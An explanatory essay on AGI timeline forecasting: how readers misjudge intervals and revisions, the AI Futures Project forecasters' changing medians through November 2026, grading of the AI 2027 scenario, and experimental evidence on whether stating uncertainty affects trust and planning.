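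If an AGI forecaster publishes only the 25th and 75th percentiles, the outcome will fall outside that range half of the time when the forecasts are perfectly calibrated. The forecaster should therefore expect many people to call the forecast wrong that often. With an 80% interval, this would happen one time in five. These reactions may also tempt forecasters to publish very wide ranges. In a related experiment with two volcano forecasts, people rated the prediction of a lava flow at the very end of the wide range as no less correct than the prediction of one closer to its centre.

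### One revision looks like a trend

A reader who sees a forecaster's median move later may expect it to keep moving later. Hohle and Teigen (2015) tested this in five studies in *Forecasting forecasts*. In the first, 62 Norwegian students read that a climate scientist now saw a 70% chance of a temperature rise of about 3°C by 2100. Half read that her earlier estimate was 60%, and the other half read that it was 80%. They then guessed what estimate she would give in ten years.

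| Earlier forecast | Latest forecast | Average guess for the next one | Expected the change to continue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 70% | 75.4% | 78% |
| 80% | 70% | 62.2% | 66% |

Both groups had the same latest forecast, but their guesses were 13 percentage points apart. In a second study, with 243 Americans, 73% expected the trend to continue when a scientist had made the forecasts and 68% when a computer had, so people were probably not mainly allowing for human forecasters' reluctance to change their minds. Across the studies, between 2% and 22% of each group gave the latest forecast as their best guess for the next one.

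The latest forecast is usually the best guess because a forecaster who expects to raise a probability later should raise it now. This rule holds for the chance of AGI by a fixed date. In the invented forecast, the chance of AGI by the end of 2030 is 62%. If it has not come by the end of 2027, that chance falls to 31 ÷ 69, or about 45%. But there is also a 31% chance that AGI will have arrived by then, which would raise it to 100%. The average of the two, weighted by their probabilities, is:

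0.31 × 100% + 0.69 × 45% ≈ 62%

A forecaster expects no change, on average, in the probability of AGI by a given year. But the median date moves later whenever time passes without AGI or other new evidence. A reader is right to expect a small delay in each such year, but the size of the last revision is a poor guide to the next one.

Daniel Kokotajlo's revisions show how extrapolating from past updates can fail. His median moved later four times between February 2025 and January 2026, but the next update moved it about a year and a half earlier. In that update's subtitle, the AI Futures Project reminded readers that it had said it would update in both directions.

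### Two forecasters' medians since 2018

The table shows the median AGI dates that the AI Futures Project has recorded for Kokotajlo and his colleague Eli Lifland, extended to November 2026 with the group's later updates. The April 2026 medians are approximate, because the group reported only that both had moved earlier by about a year and a half.

| Forecast made | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Main reasons for the change |
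|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | About 2070 | No record | |
| Early 2020 | About 2050 | No record | None recorded |
| November 2020 | 2030 | No record | This forecast was for a "point of no return" |
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 | |
| July 2022 | 2029 | 2050 | Lifland had underestimated AI's progress on two tests |
| December 2022 | 2027 | No new record | Kokotajlo had joined OpenAI |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 | Probably faster progress, such as GPT-4 |
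| Mid-2024 | 2027 | 2035 | Lifland had spent time with people who expected AGI sooner |
| December 2024 | 2027 | 2032 | An early timelines model, and high scores on a research test |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 | The finished model, which moved the two men in opposite directions |
| July to August 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 | For Lifland, corrections to the model and a study in which AI slowed programmers down |
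| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 | Slower progress than in AI 2027, and early results from a new model |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 | |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 | Faster progress in AI agents that write code |
| November 2026 | 35% to 65% chance before 2028 | 35% to 65% chance before 2028 | METR's report on Anthropic |

The last row gives a range for all the authors together, assuming nobody deliberately slows AI down much. It implies medians fairly close to the start of 2028.

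Time passing without AGI can only move a forecaster's median later, so any move earlier must come from new evidence, new arguments or a change in the event being forecast. These must explain all of Kokotajlo's move from about 2070 to 2027 and Lifland's from 2060 to 2031.

A rough calculation shows that the passage of time explains little of the 2025 delay, which newspapers reported as a postponed prediction. Suppose that in April 2025 Kokotajlo had given AGI a 5% chance of arriving before the end of the year. When it didn't arrive, his new median would have been the old 52.5th percentile, which in the invented forecast is three months after the old median. His median actually moved by about two and a half years, so more than two of those years came from a change of mind. Most of Lifland's move of three and a half years was also a change of mind, since he gave an early arrival even less probability.

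The authors therefore can't defend the delay as simple arithmetic, and they haven't tried to. They gave reasons for it, such as the study of programmers, but the events of 2026 suggest that they gave some of those reasons too much weight.

The Bank of England checked whether its forecasts changed too slowly by looking for runs of revisions in the same direction. Both men's records contain such runs. Between 2021 and April 2025, Lifland revised his median five times, always to an earlier date. If each revision had been equally likely to go either way, the chance of all five going the same way would have been 1 in 16. Kokotajlo's medians moved earlier until the end of 2022, later from February 2025 to January 2026, and then earlier again. These runs suggest that both men responded to news too slowly. In 2021, for example, Lifland was deliberately discounting the views of people in AI because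 he thought the field attracted people who expected AGI soon. But the records are short, and some early dates are reconstructions or concern other events.

Mowshowitz made the same complaint about the forecasts of November 2026. He agreed with their direction but thought people were correcting an earlier failure to update. He asked why they had needed METR's report to believe what Anthropic and OpenAI were already saying about their own progress.

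### A surprise with a probability below 4%

In the November update, Lifland and colleagues admit an error unusually clearly. They inferred a 1.7-fold speed-up from METR's report, but less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had put the chance of that speed-up below 4%.

An outcome with a 4% chance should happen one time in 25, and this group has made many forecasts. But a forecaster who gave it 4% gets a Brier score of 0.92, close to the worst possible. The speed-up was also central to the model, which is meant to show how AI will accelerate AI research. The group treated the result as a sign that the model was wrong and looked for the cause, but reached no strong conclusions. The main doubt is whether the outcome occurred, because METR's estimate is uncertain. If the true speed-up was smaller, the model made a smaller error.

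Lifland and colleagues updated the forecast by keeping only the simulations that matched METR's estimate. Those simulations gave the February 2027 date for the full automation of AI research. Also requiring a speed-up of 1.2 times in May 2026 moved the date later, because growth from May to November was slower in the simulations that remained than in most of the others. The invented forecaster updates the same way when a year passes, by discarding the futures in which AGI has already arrived.

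This method is only as reliable as the simulations that match what happened. If a model gave the actual outcome a probability of less than 4%, more than 96% of its simulations have to be discarded, and the rest may match for the wrong reasons. The paper partly allowed for this by also using several simpler methods, most of which gave later dates.

In January, newspapers portrayed the forecasters as expecting AI too soon, but by November AI had progressed faster than their model predicted.

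### Grading AI 2027 by its pace

Forecasters can also learn from smaller predictions that can be checked before AGI arrives. Redwood Research gave Anthropic some credit for predicting powerful AI by early 2027, but wished the company had also made predictions for the time before then. The AI 2027 scenario contains many such predictions, and Lifland and Kokotajlo, who helped write it, graded those for 2025 in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026).

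In February 2026, they estimated that events overall were moving at roughly 65% of the scenario's pace, which means AI takes ten months to make the progress that the scenario covers in six and a half. They also judged most of the descriptive predictions to be on schedule, though the leading American companies were no more than two months apart, instead of three to nine as in the scenario.

The result depends on how they average. Across their 15 numerical predictions, the mean pace was 75% and the median 84%. But seven of the 15 were about computing power, so they first averaged within each category, which gave 58% to 66%. This was sensible because they were less uncertain about how much computing power companies would have than about what AI could do with it.

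They then used the pace to adjust the scenario's dates. In AI 2027, AI goes from automating all coding to superintelligence during 2027, which is 21 to 33 months after publication. At 65% of the pace:

- start: 21 ÷ 0.65 ≈ 32 months, or late 2027
- end: 33 ÷ 0.65 ≈ 51 months, or mid-2029

After allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff, they moved the period to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. By July 2026, new data had raised the estimated pace to about 75%, and in August they estimated it at 70% to 90%. At 75%, the same simple division gives a period from August 2027 to the end of 2028.

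A critic in the newsletter Second Thoughts argued that the 65% mostly reflected benchmark scores and data centre construction, which are weak measures of how useful AI is in practice. The authors estimated that AI's speed-up of AI research, the measure closest to the scenario's main argument, was only 17% of what they had predicted. One of them replied that AI companies' revenue, another sign of practical usefulness, had since overtaken the scenario's forecast. The AI Futures Project also explained that it had set the starting point for the speed-up too high, before the study of programmers came out. By its later estimate, the speed-up at the end of 2025 was about what the project had originally assumed for the beginning of that year.

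By November the authors had reversed their view of AI's effect on research and put it ahead of the scenario. Some of that change may be real acceleration, but the measurements are also poor, as the authors had acknowledged. The pace method is most reliable for things that are easy to measure, which matter less for the arrival of AGI. A reader of the grading on LessWrong pointed out that some of the scenario's most important claims, such as those about whether an AI's goals are what its developers intended, can't yet be graded.

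### Forecasts that were too slow

When Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of AI forecasts in October 2026, most of the errors went the same way. These are some of the forecasts that Todd compared with events:

| Question | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of hard maths problems | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
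| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves a major open problem in mathematics | AI researchers' median: about 2054 | September 2026 |

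Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts did somewhat better. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd found that people could have forecast progress quite well by assuming that whatever the leaders predicted in six months would take six to 18 months.

The rule about passed medians applies to early arrivals too. The AI researchers' median date for the maths result was 2054, so they gave it a 50% chance of coming sooner. Nobody can tell how badly they did without knowing what probability they gave to the first two years. Todd's forecast is easier to score because he gave such a result only a 7% chance by December 2027, which gives a Brier score of 0.93², or about 0.86.

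Many of Todd's forecasts were too low for the same reason. AI progress sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 he could not tell whether it would stay fast or return to the older trend, so he often forecast something halfway between, but progress stayed fast. He also treated a rise from 2% to 4% on a test as small, though it can take as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%. He says his forecasts improved after he corrected both mistakes at the end of 2025.

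Todd and most others rightly expected no large effect on employment or economic output by then. Todd's forecast of $225 billion in revenue for leading AI companies by the end of 2026 may turn out too high.

Todd ranks AI 2027 among the most accurate forecasts, although it was somewhat too fast overall. It underestimated revenue, predicting that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning at a rate of about $65 billion. Good forecasts of revenue and test scores do not prove that someone is right about AGI. Still, a reader who judged forecasters only by whether their AGI date had moved later would have rated AI 2027 lower in January 2026, and might have trusted people whose forecasts for 2026 were less accurate.

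## Does stating uncertainty cost trust or attention?

A published distribution lets people judge a forecaster fairly, but only if they read it. Someone who would rather publish a single year could argue as follows:

1. People act only on what they notice.
2. They notice a year, but not a distribution.
3. Ignoring a warning about AGI does them more harm than misreading it.
4. A forecaster who wants people to act should therefore give them a year.

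People have to believe a forecast before they act on it, and many think a single year is easier to believe. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman wrote that an unbiased appreciation of uncertainty "is not what people and organizations want", as quoted in Chicago Booth Review's *Why Uncertain Advice Might Be Better Than Overconfidence* (2020). In *Decision-makers don't dislike uncertain advice* (2022), an economist who prepares population projections for local councils reports that planners usually want one number, partly because uncertainty is hard to explain to elected officials.

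### Which kinds of uncertainty cost trust

Most experiments suggest that people do not mind uncertainty if the forecaster states it in numbers. The table applies their results to AGI forecasts, which none of the experiments tested.

| What a forecaster might write | Usual effect of this kind of statement on trust |
|---|---|
| "A 62% chance by the end of 2030" | None, or a gain |
| "An 80% chance of arrival between mid-2026 and mid-2048" | None, or a small gain or loss |
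| "2029, but there is some uncertainty about that" | Less trust in the date, and sometimes in the forecaster |
| "I'm not sure, but I think 2029" | Less trust in the forecaster |
| "2026 to 2048, but politics could affect this in unpredictable ways" | No gain, possibly a loss |
| "Other experts disagree" | Often a loss |

The difference between the first and fourth rows comes from *Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?* (Gaertig and Simmons, 2018). In its 11 studies, 4,806 people received advice about uncertain events, mostly sports games. Some advisers said that a team would win, some gave it a 57% chance, and some began with "I am not sure". People rated the unsure advisers lower, but they rated a numerical chance at least as highly as a flat prediction. In one comparison quoted in *Decision-makers don't dislike uncertain advice*, people chose between two advisers, only one of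 whom gave an approximate chance. The second adviser was chosen by 82% of people when that adviser gave the chance, and by 16% when the first adviser did.

There were two exceptions. People disliked the word "probably", according to Chicago Booth Review, and they preferred chances such as 73% or 85% to chances near 50%, according to INSEAD Knowledge. That preference is awkward for AGI forecasters who present their median as an even chance.

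People also follow advice slightly more often when it includes a statement of uncertainty. Gaertig and Simmons (2023, *Are People More or Less Likely to Follow Advice That Is Accompanied…*) ran 12 studies with 17,615 participants. Participants made a prediction, such as the total points in a football game, and then saw the best guess of a model or an adviser. In most of the studies, they then chose which prediction to submit for a bonus. They picked the advice about three percentage points more often when it came with a range, and the effect went in the same direction in all but one of the studies.

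The third row of the table rests mainly on research about present facts. In *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020) showed 4,249 people short texts about subjects such as British unemployment. Some texts gave a single figure, some added a range, and others added that the figure "could be somewhat higher or lower". Across four experiments, the range lowered trust in the figure by 0.15 standard deviations and had almost no effect on trust in its source (0.03). The vague sentence lowered trust in the figure by 0.55 and trust in its source by 0.21. In a fifth experiment, on the BBC News website, 1,531 readers trusted an unemployment rate of 3.9% just as much when the article added "between 3.7% and 4.1%".

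*The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues, 2023) extended this to forecasts. During the Covid pandemic, the researchers told some of 2,309 people in Britain to expect about 591 deaths a day in the coming week, and told others the current number. Adding a range (371 to 1,081 for the forecast) did not significantly change trust in the number or its source. Saying only that there was "some uncertainty" reduced trust in the number. In a larger study of current figures, with 10,519 people in 12 countries, a range lowered trust in the number, but only by 0.15 points on a seven-point scale. Kerr and colleagues never found that stating uncertainty increased trust.

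Stating uncertainty increased trust in scientists in an experiment on sea-level forecasts. Stanford News' *Stanford research shows how uncertainty in scientific predictions can help and harm* (2019) reports that Lauren Howe and colleagues gave 1,174 Americans a forecast of a four-foot rise over the next century. When the forecast added that the rise could be as little as one foot or as much as seven, the share of people with high trust in scientists was 7.9 percentage points higher. Adding only the worst case did not increase trust, according to the abstract of the paper, *Acknowledging uncertainty impacts public acceptance of climate scientists’ predictions* (2019). An AGI forecaster who says "it could come as early as 2026" without giving a late date similarly states only one end of the range.

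Half of the participants also read that storm surges could make the damage worse in unpredictable ways. High trust was 4.9 points lower among them than among people who had read only the four-foot estimate. *A review of the effects of uncertainty in public science communication* (Gustafson and Rice, 2020) records this combination as having no significant effect, so the safest conclusion is that the warning cancelled the gain.

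Gustafson and Rice's review covers 68 experiments with 38,947 people. Most of the harmful effects of stating uncertainty came from experiments that presented it as disagreement among experts or conflicting evidence. The review concludes that ranges and probabilities had only positive effects or none, although its table lists an early set of experiments in which ranges raised trust but made the source seem less expert. Many of the studies were small, and researchers may have left some disappointing results unpublished.

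AGI forecasters can't hide that experts disagree, but giving only single years makes the disagreement look worse because it leaves out how much the experts' distributions overlap.

### Evidence in favour of the single year

Averages can hide people who react badly to ranges. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, a 2019 review, reports that in a group of earlier studies, 25% to 49% of participants saw ranges as a sign of honesty and competence, while 8% to 20% saw them as a sign of dishonesty and incompetence.

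People also take precision as a sign of confidence. InvestmentNews' *More precise numbers = more investment confidence* describes a game in which 163 people guessed product prices and chose advisers from an audience. They preferred advisers who had suggested precise prices, such as $63 instead of $60. Gaertig and Simmons cite other research in which people preferred overconfident advisers to well-calibrated ones, at least when they could not easily find out who had been accurate. People usually can't check the accuracy of AGI forecasts either, since the outcome may be decades away.

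How people react to a range may depend on whether they think the outcome can be known. Rude, Fox and Hershfield (2023), in *Evaluating Point and Range Predictions Under Epistemic vs. Aleatory Uncertainty*, asked 299 people about investment forecasts, contractors' bids and climate projections. People who thought an outcome was mostly random tended to prefer a range, and people who thought an expert could know it in advance tended to prefer a single number (correlations of 0.35 to 0.43). Someone who believes AI companies have a secret schedule for AGI may therefore see a wide range as evasive.

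The ranges in most of these studies were also much narrower than the range in an AGI forecast. The highest number of Covid deaths in the British forecast was about three times the lowest, and the highest sea-level rise was seven times the lowest. In the invented forecast, made at the start of 2025, the 80% interval runs from 1.5 to 23.5 years away, so the longest wait is almost 16 times the shortest. People might trust such a wide range less or stop paying attention.

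### Whether the title helped AI 2027 spread

The second premise, that people notice a year but not a distribution, has some support. Journalists rarely showed the Bank of England's fan charts, but several newspapers wrote about the dates in AI 2027. Eli Lifland told AXRP that the attention the scenario got was at about the 90th percentile of what he had expected. He thought the name was one reason so many people focused on when AGI would arrive. In his view, many of them rightly became more open to AGI coming soon, but some fixed on exactly 2027 or were annoyed that that year was not the team's median.

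This suggests that the year affected what people talked about, but not that it brought them to the website. AI 2027 had other advantages. Lifland thinks people find a concrete story more compelling than an abstract argument, and said Scott Alexander's rewriting probably contributed a lot to the scenario's success. Nobody published the same story under another title for comparison, and it might have spread just as far if it had been called "What Superintelligence Looks Like", the title Kokotajlo first wanted.

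Researchers could test this by showing people the same scenario, randomly assigning a title with or without a date, and counting how many open it. A week later, they could ask the readers when the authors expected AGI. The title with a date might attract more readers and also leave more of them with the wrong answer.

Even if a year in the title attracts readers, a forecaster can still give a probability in the first sentence below it. AI 2027 explained the year in a footnote, so its example does not show how well a more prominent explanation would work.

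### What a planner loses with one year

The third premise, that being ignored is worse than being misread, is most plausible for people who would otherwise do nothing. Someone who has never thought about AGI may be better prepared after hearing "2027", even if they wrongly take it as certain. A planner who has asked for a forecast is already paying attention, and may plan badly if given only a single year.

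Suppose that at the start of 2025 a government department is considering a precaution that costs £10 million and protects it only if AGI arrives by the end of 2026. If AGI arrives by then and the department is unprepared, it will lose £100 million. The invented forecast gives that a 15% chance, so the expected loss without the precaution is:

0.15 × £100 million = £15 million

The department should pay the £10 million. The precaution is worth its price whenever the chance of AGI is above 10% (£10 million ÷ £100 million). But a planner who knows only the median, August 2029, would see no reason to prepare for 2026, and so would accept an expected loss £5 million greater than the price of the precaution. A planner who knows only the most likely year, 2027, could make the same mistake.

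Other planners need different parts of the distribution. If the precaution cost £20 million, it would be worth buying only if the chance of arrival were above 20%. The department should then turn it down, unless the same price also covered 2027, when the chance reaches 31%. The median is the relevant date only when a precaution costs half the loss it would prevent.

A single early year can also make people give up long projects too soon. Suppose a five-year project starts in January 2025 and becomes worthless if AGI arrives before it is finished. The invented forecast gives AGI a 54% chance of arriving by the end of 2029, so the project has a 46% chance of finishing in time, compared with 96% for a one-year project. If the long project would be worth three times as much as the short one when finished, it is still the better choice (3 × 0.46 = 1.38 against 0.96), but someone who had heard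 only "AGI in 2027" would drop it.

### Hedging, or concentrating on the early years

In *Broad Timelines*, Toby Ord argues that slow projects can be worthwhile even if transformative AI might arrive before they have an effect. He estimates that a book needs about five years to have an effect and that transformative AI has about a one in five chance of arriving in that time, so the book keeps about 80% of the value it would otherwise have. He thinks the same reasoning can justify founding a research field, building an organisation or finishing a PhD, because such projects can grow for years. For example, he co-founded Giving What We Can in 2009 for people who pledge part of their income to charity, and it has since gained more than 10,000 members.

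Ord wants governments, academics and civil society to do more to prepare for AGI arriving early, when the world would be least ready. But he suspects that people who already work on AI risk are betting on an early arrival rather than just hedging against one. If AGI comes in 2035 or later, the leading companies, the American president and public opinion about AI may all be different, so plans that depend on today's conditions may fail.

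The online critic who accepted Ord's case for wide forecasts still thought most people should focus on short timelines. They gave a 25% chance that AI would fully automate AI research within two and a half years. They argued that each person's work matters more if AI comes early, because fewer people are working on the problem now, the danger is greater, and it is easier to plan for a world like the present one. They also thought that if the timing turned out wrong, work aimed at an early arrival would usually still be useful, more so than work aimed at a late one.

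Ord partly agrees, accepting that AI safety is probably more neglected now than it will be later, and that this sometimes matters more than the risk of finishing too late. Another reader doubted that focusing on short timelines does little harm, because AI companies can use the same reasoning to justify racing ahead.

Much of the dispute is about how likely AGI is to arrive early and how much more a person's work would achieve if it does. In the invented forecast, AGI has a 31% chance of arriving within three years and a 69% chance of arriving later or never. If work does twice as much good when AGI arrives early, the early case has a weight of 2 × 31 = 62, slightly less than the 69 for the rest. If work does three times as much good, the early case has a weight of 93 and should get most of the effort. Both sides need the distribution for this calculation because a single-year forecast doesn't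 include either percentage.

Ord's figure for the book also depends on his forecast, published in March 2026. Under the AI Futures Project's November forecast, AGI has a 35% to 65% chance of arriving before 2028 if nobody slows development much, so a five-year project that starts now would keep at most 35% to 65% of its value. Responding to the November forecasts, Mowshowitz wrote that a plan is bad if it needs more time than 2027 allows, and also bad if it has no fallback in case the crucial events come later.

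### Whether a wide range is a way to avoid being checked

Critics can fairly object that a wide range is hard to prove wrong. If someone predicts AGI in 2027, everyone can check at the end of that year, but with an 80% interval from 2026 to 2048, critics may have to wait more than 20 years, and even a miss would prove little.

Too wide a range still hurts a forecaster's score if the probabilities are public. Suppose someone spreads 80% evenly over the 22 years from mid-2026 to mid-2048, or about 3.6% a year. If AGI arrives in 2027, the invented forecaster, who gave that year 16%, will have assigned more than four times as much probability to that outcome. The objection is stronger against ranges without probabilities, such as "some time in the next few decades", because nobody can score them.

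Listeners can also misuse a wide range. Ord worries that ministers will hear that many dates are credible and pick the one that suits them. He compares this to a mayor who learns that the local volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't, because experts say it might not. A numerical probability makes this harder to excuse, because the mayor has to explain why 20% was not enough to act on.

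A single-year forecast can also be hard to check. A forecaster who names 2027 without giving a probability can say in 2028 that it was only the most likely year, and readers can't tell how likely the forecaster had thought it was.
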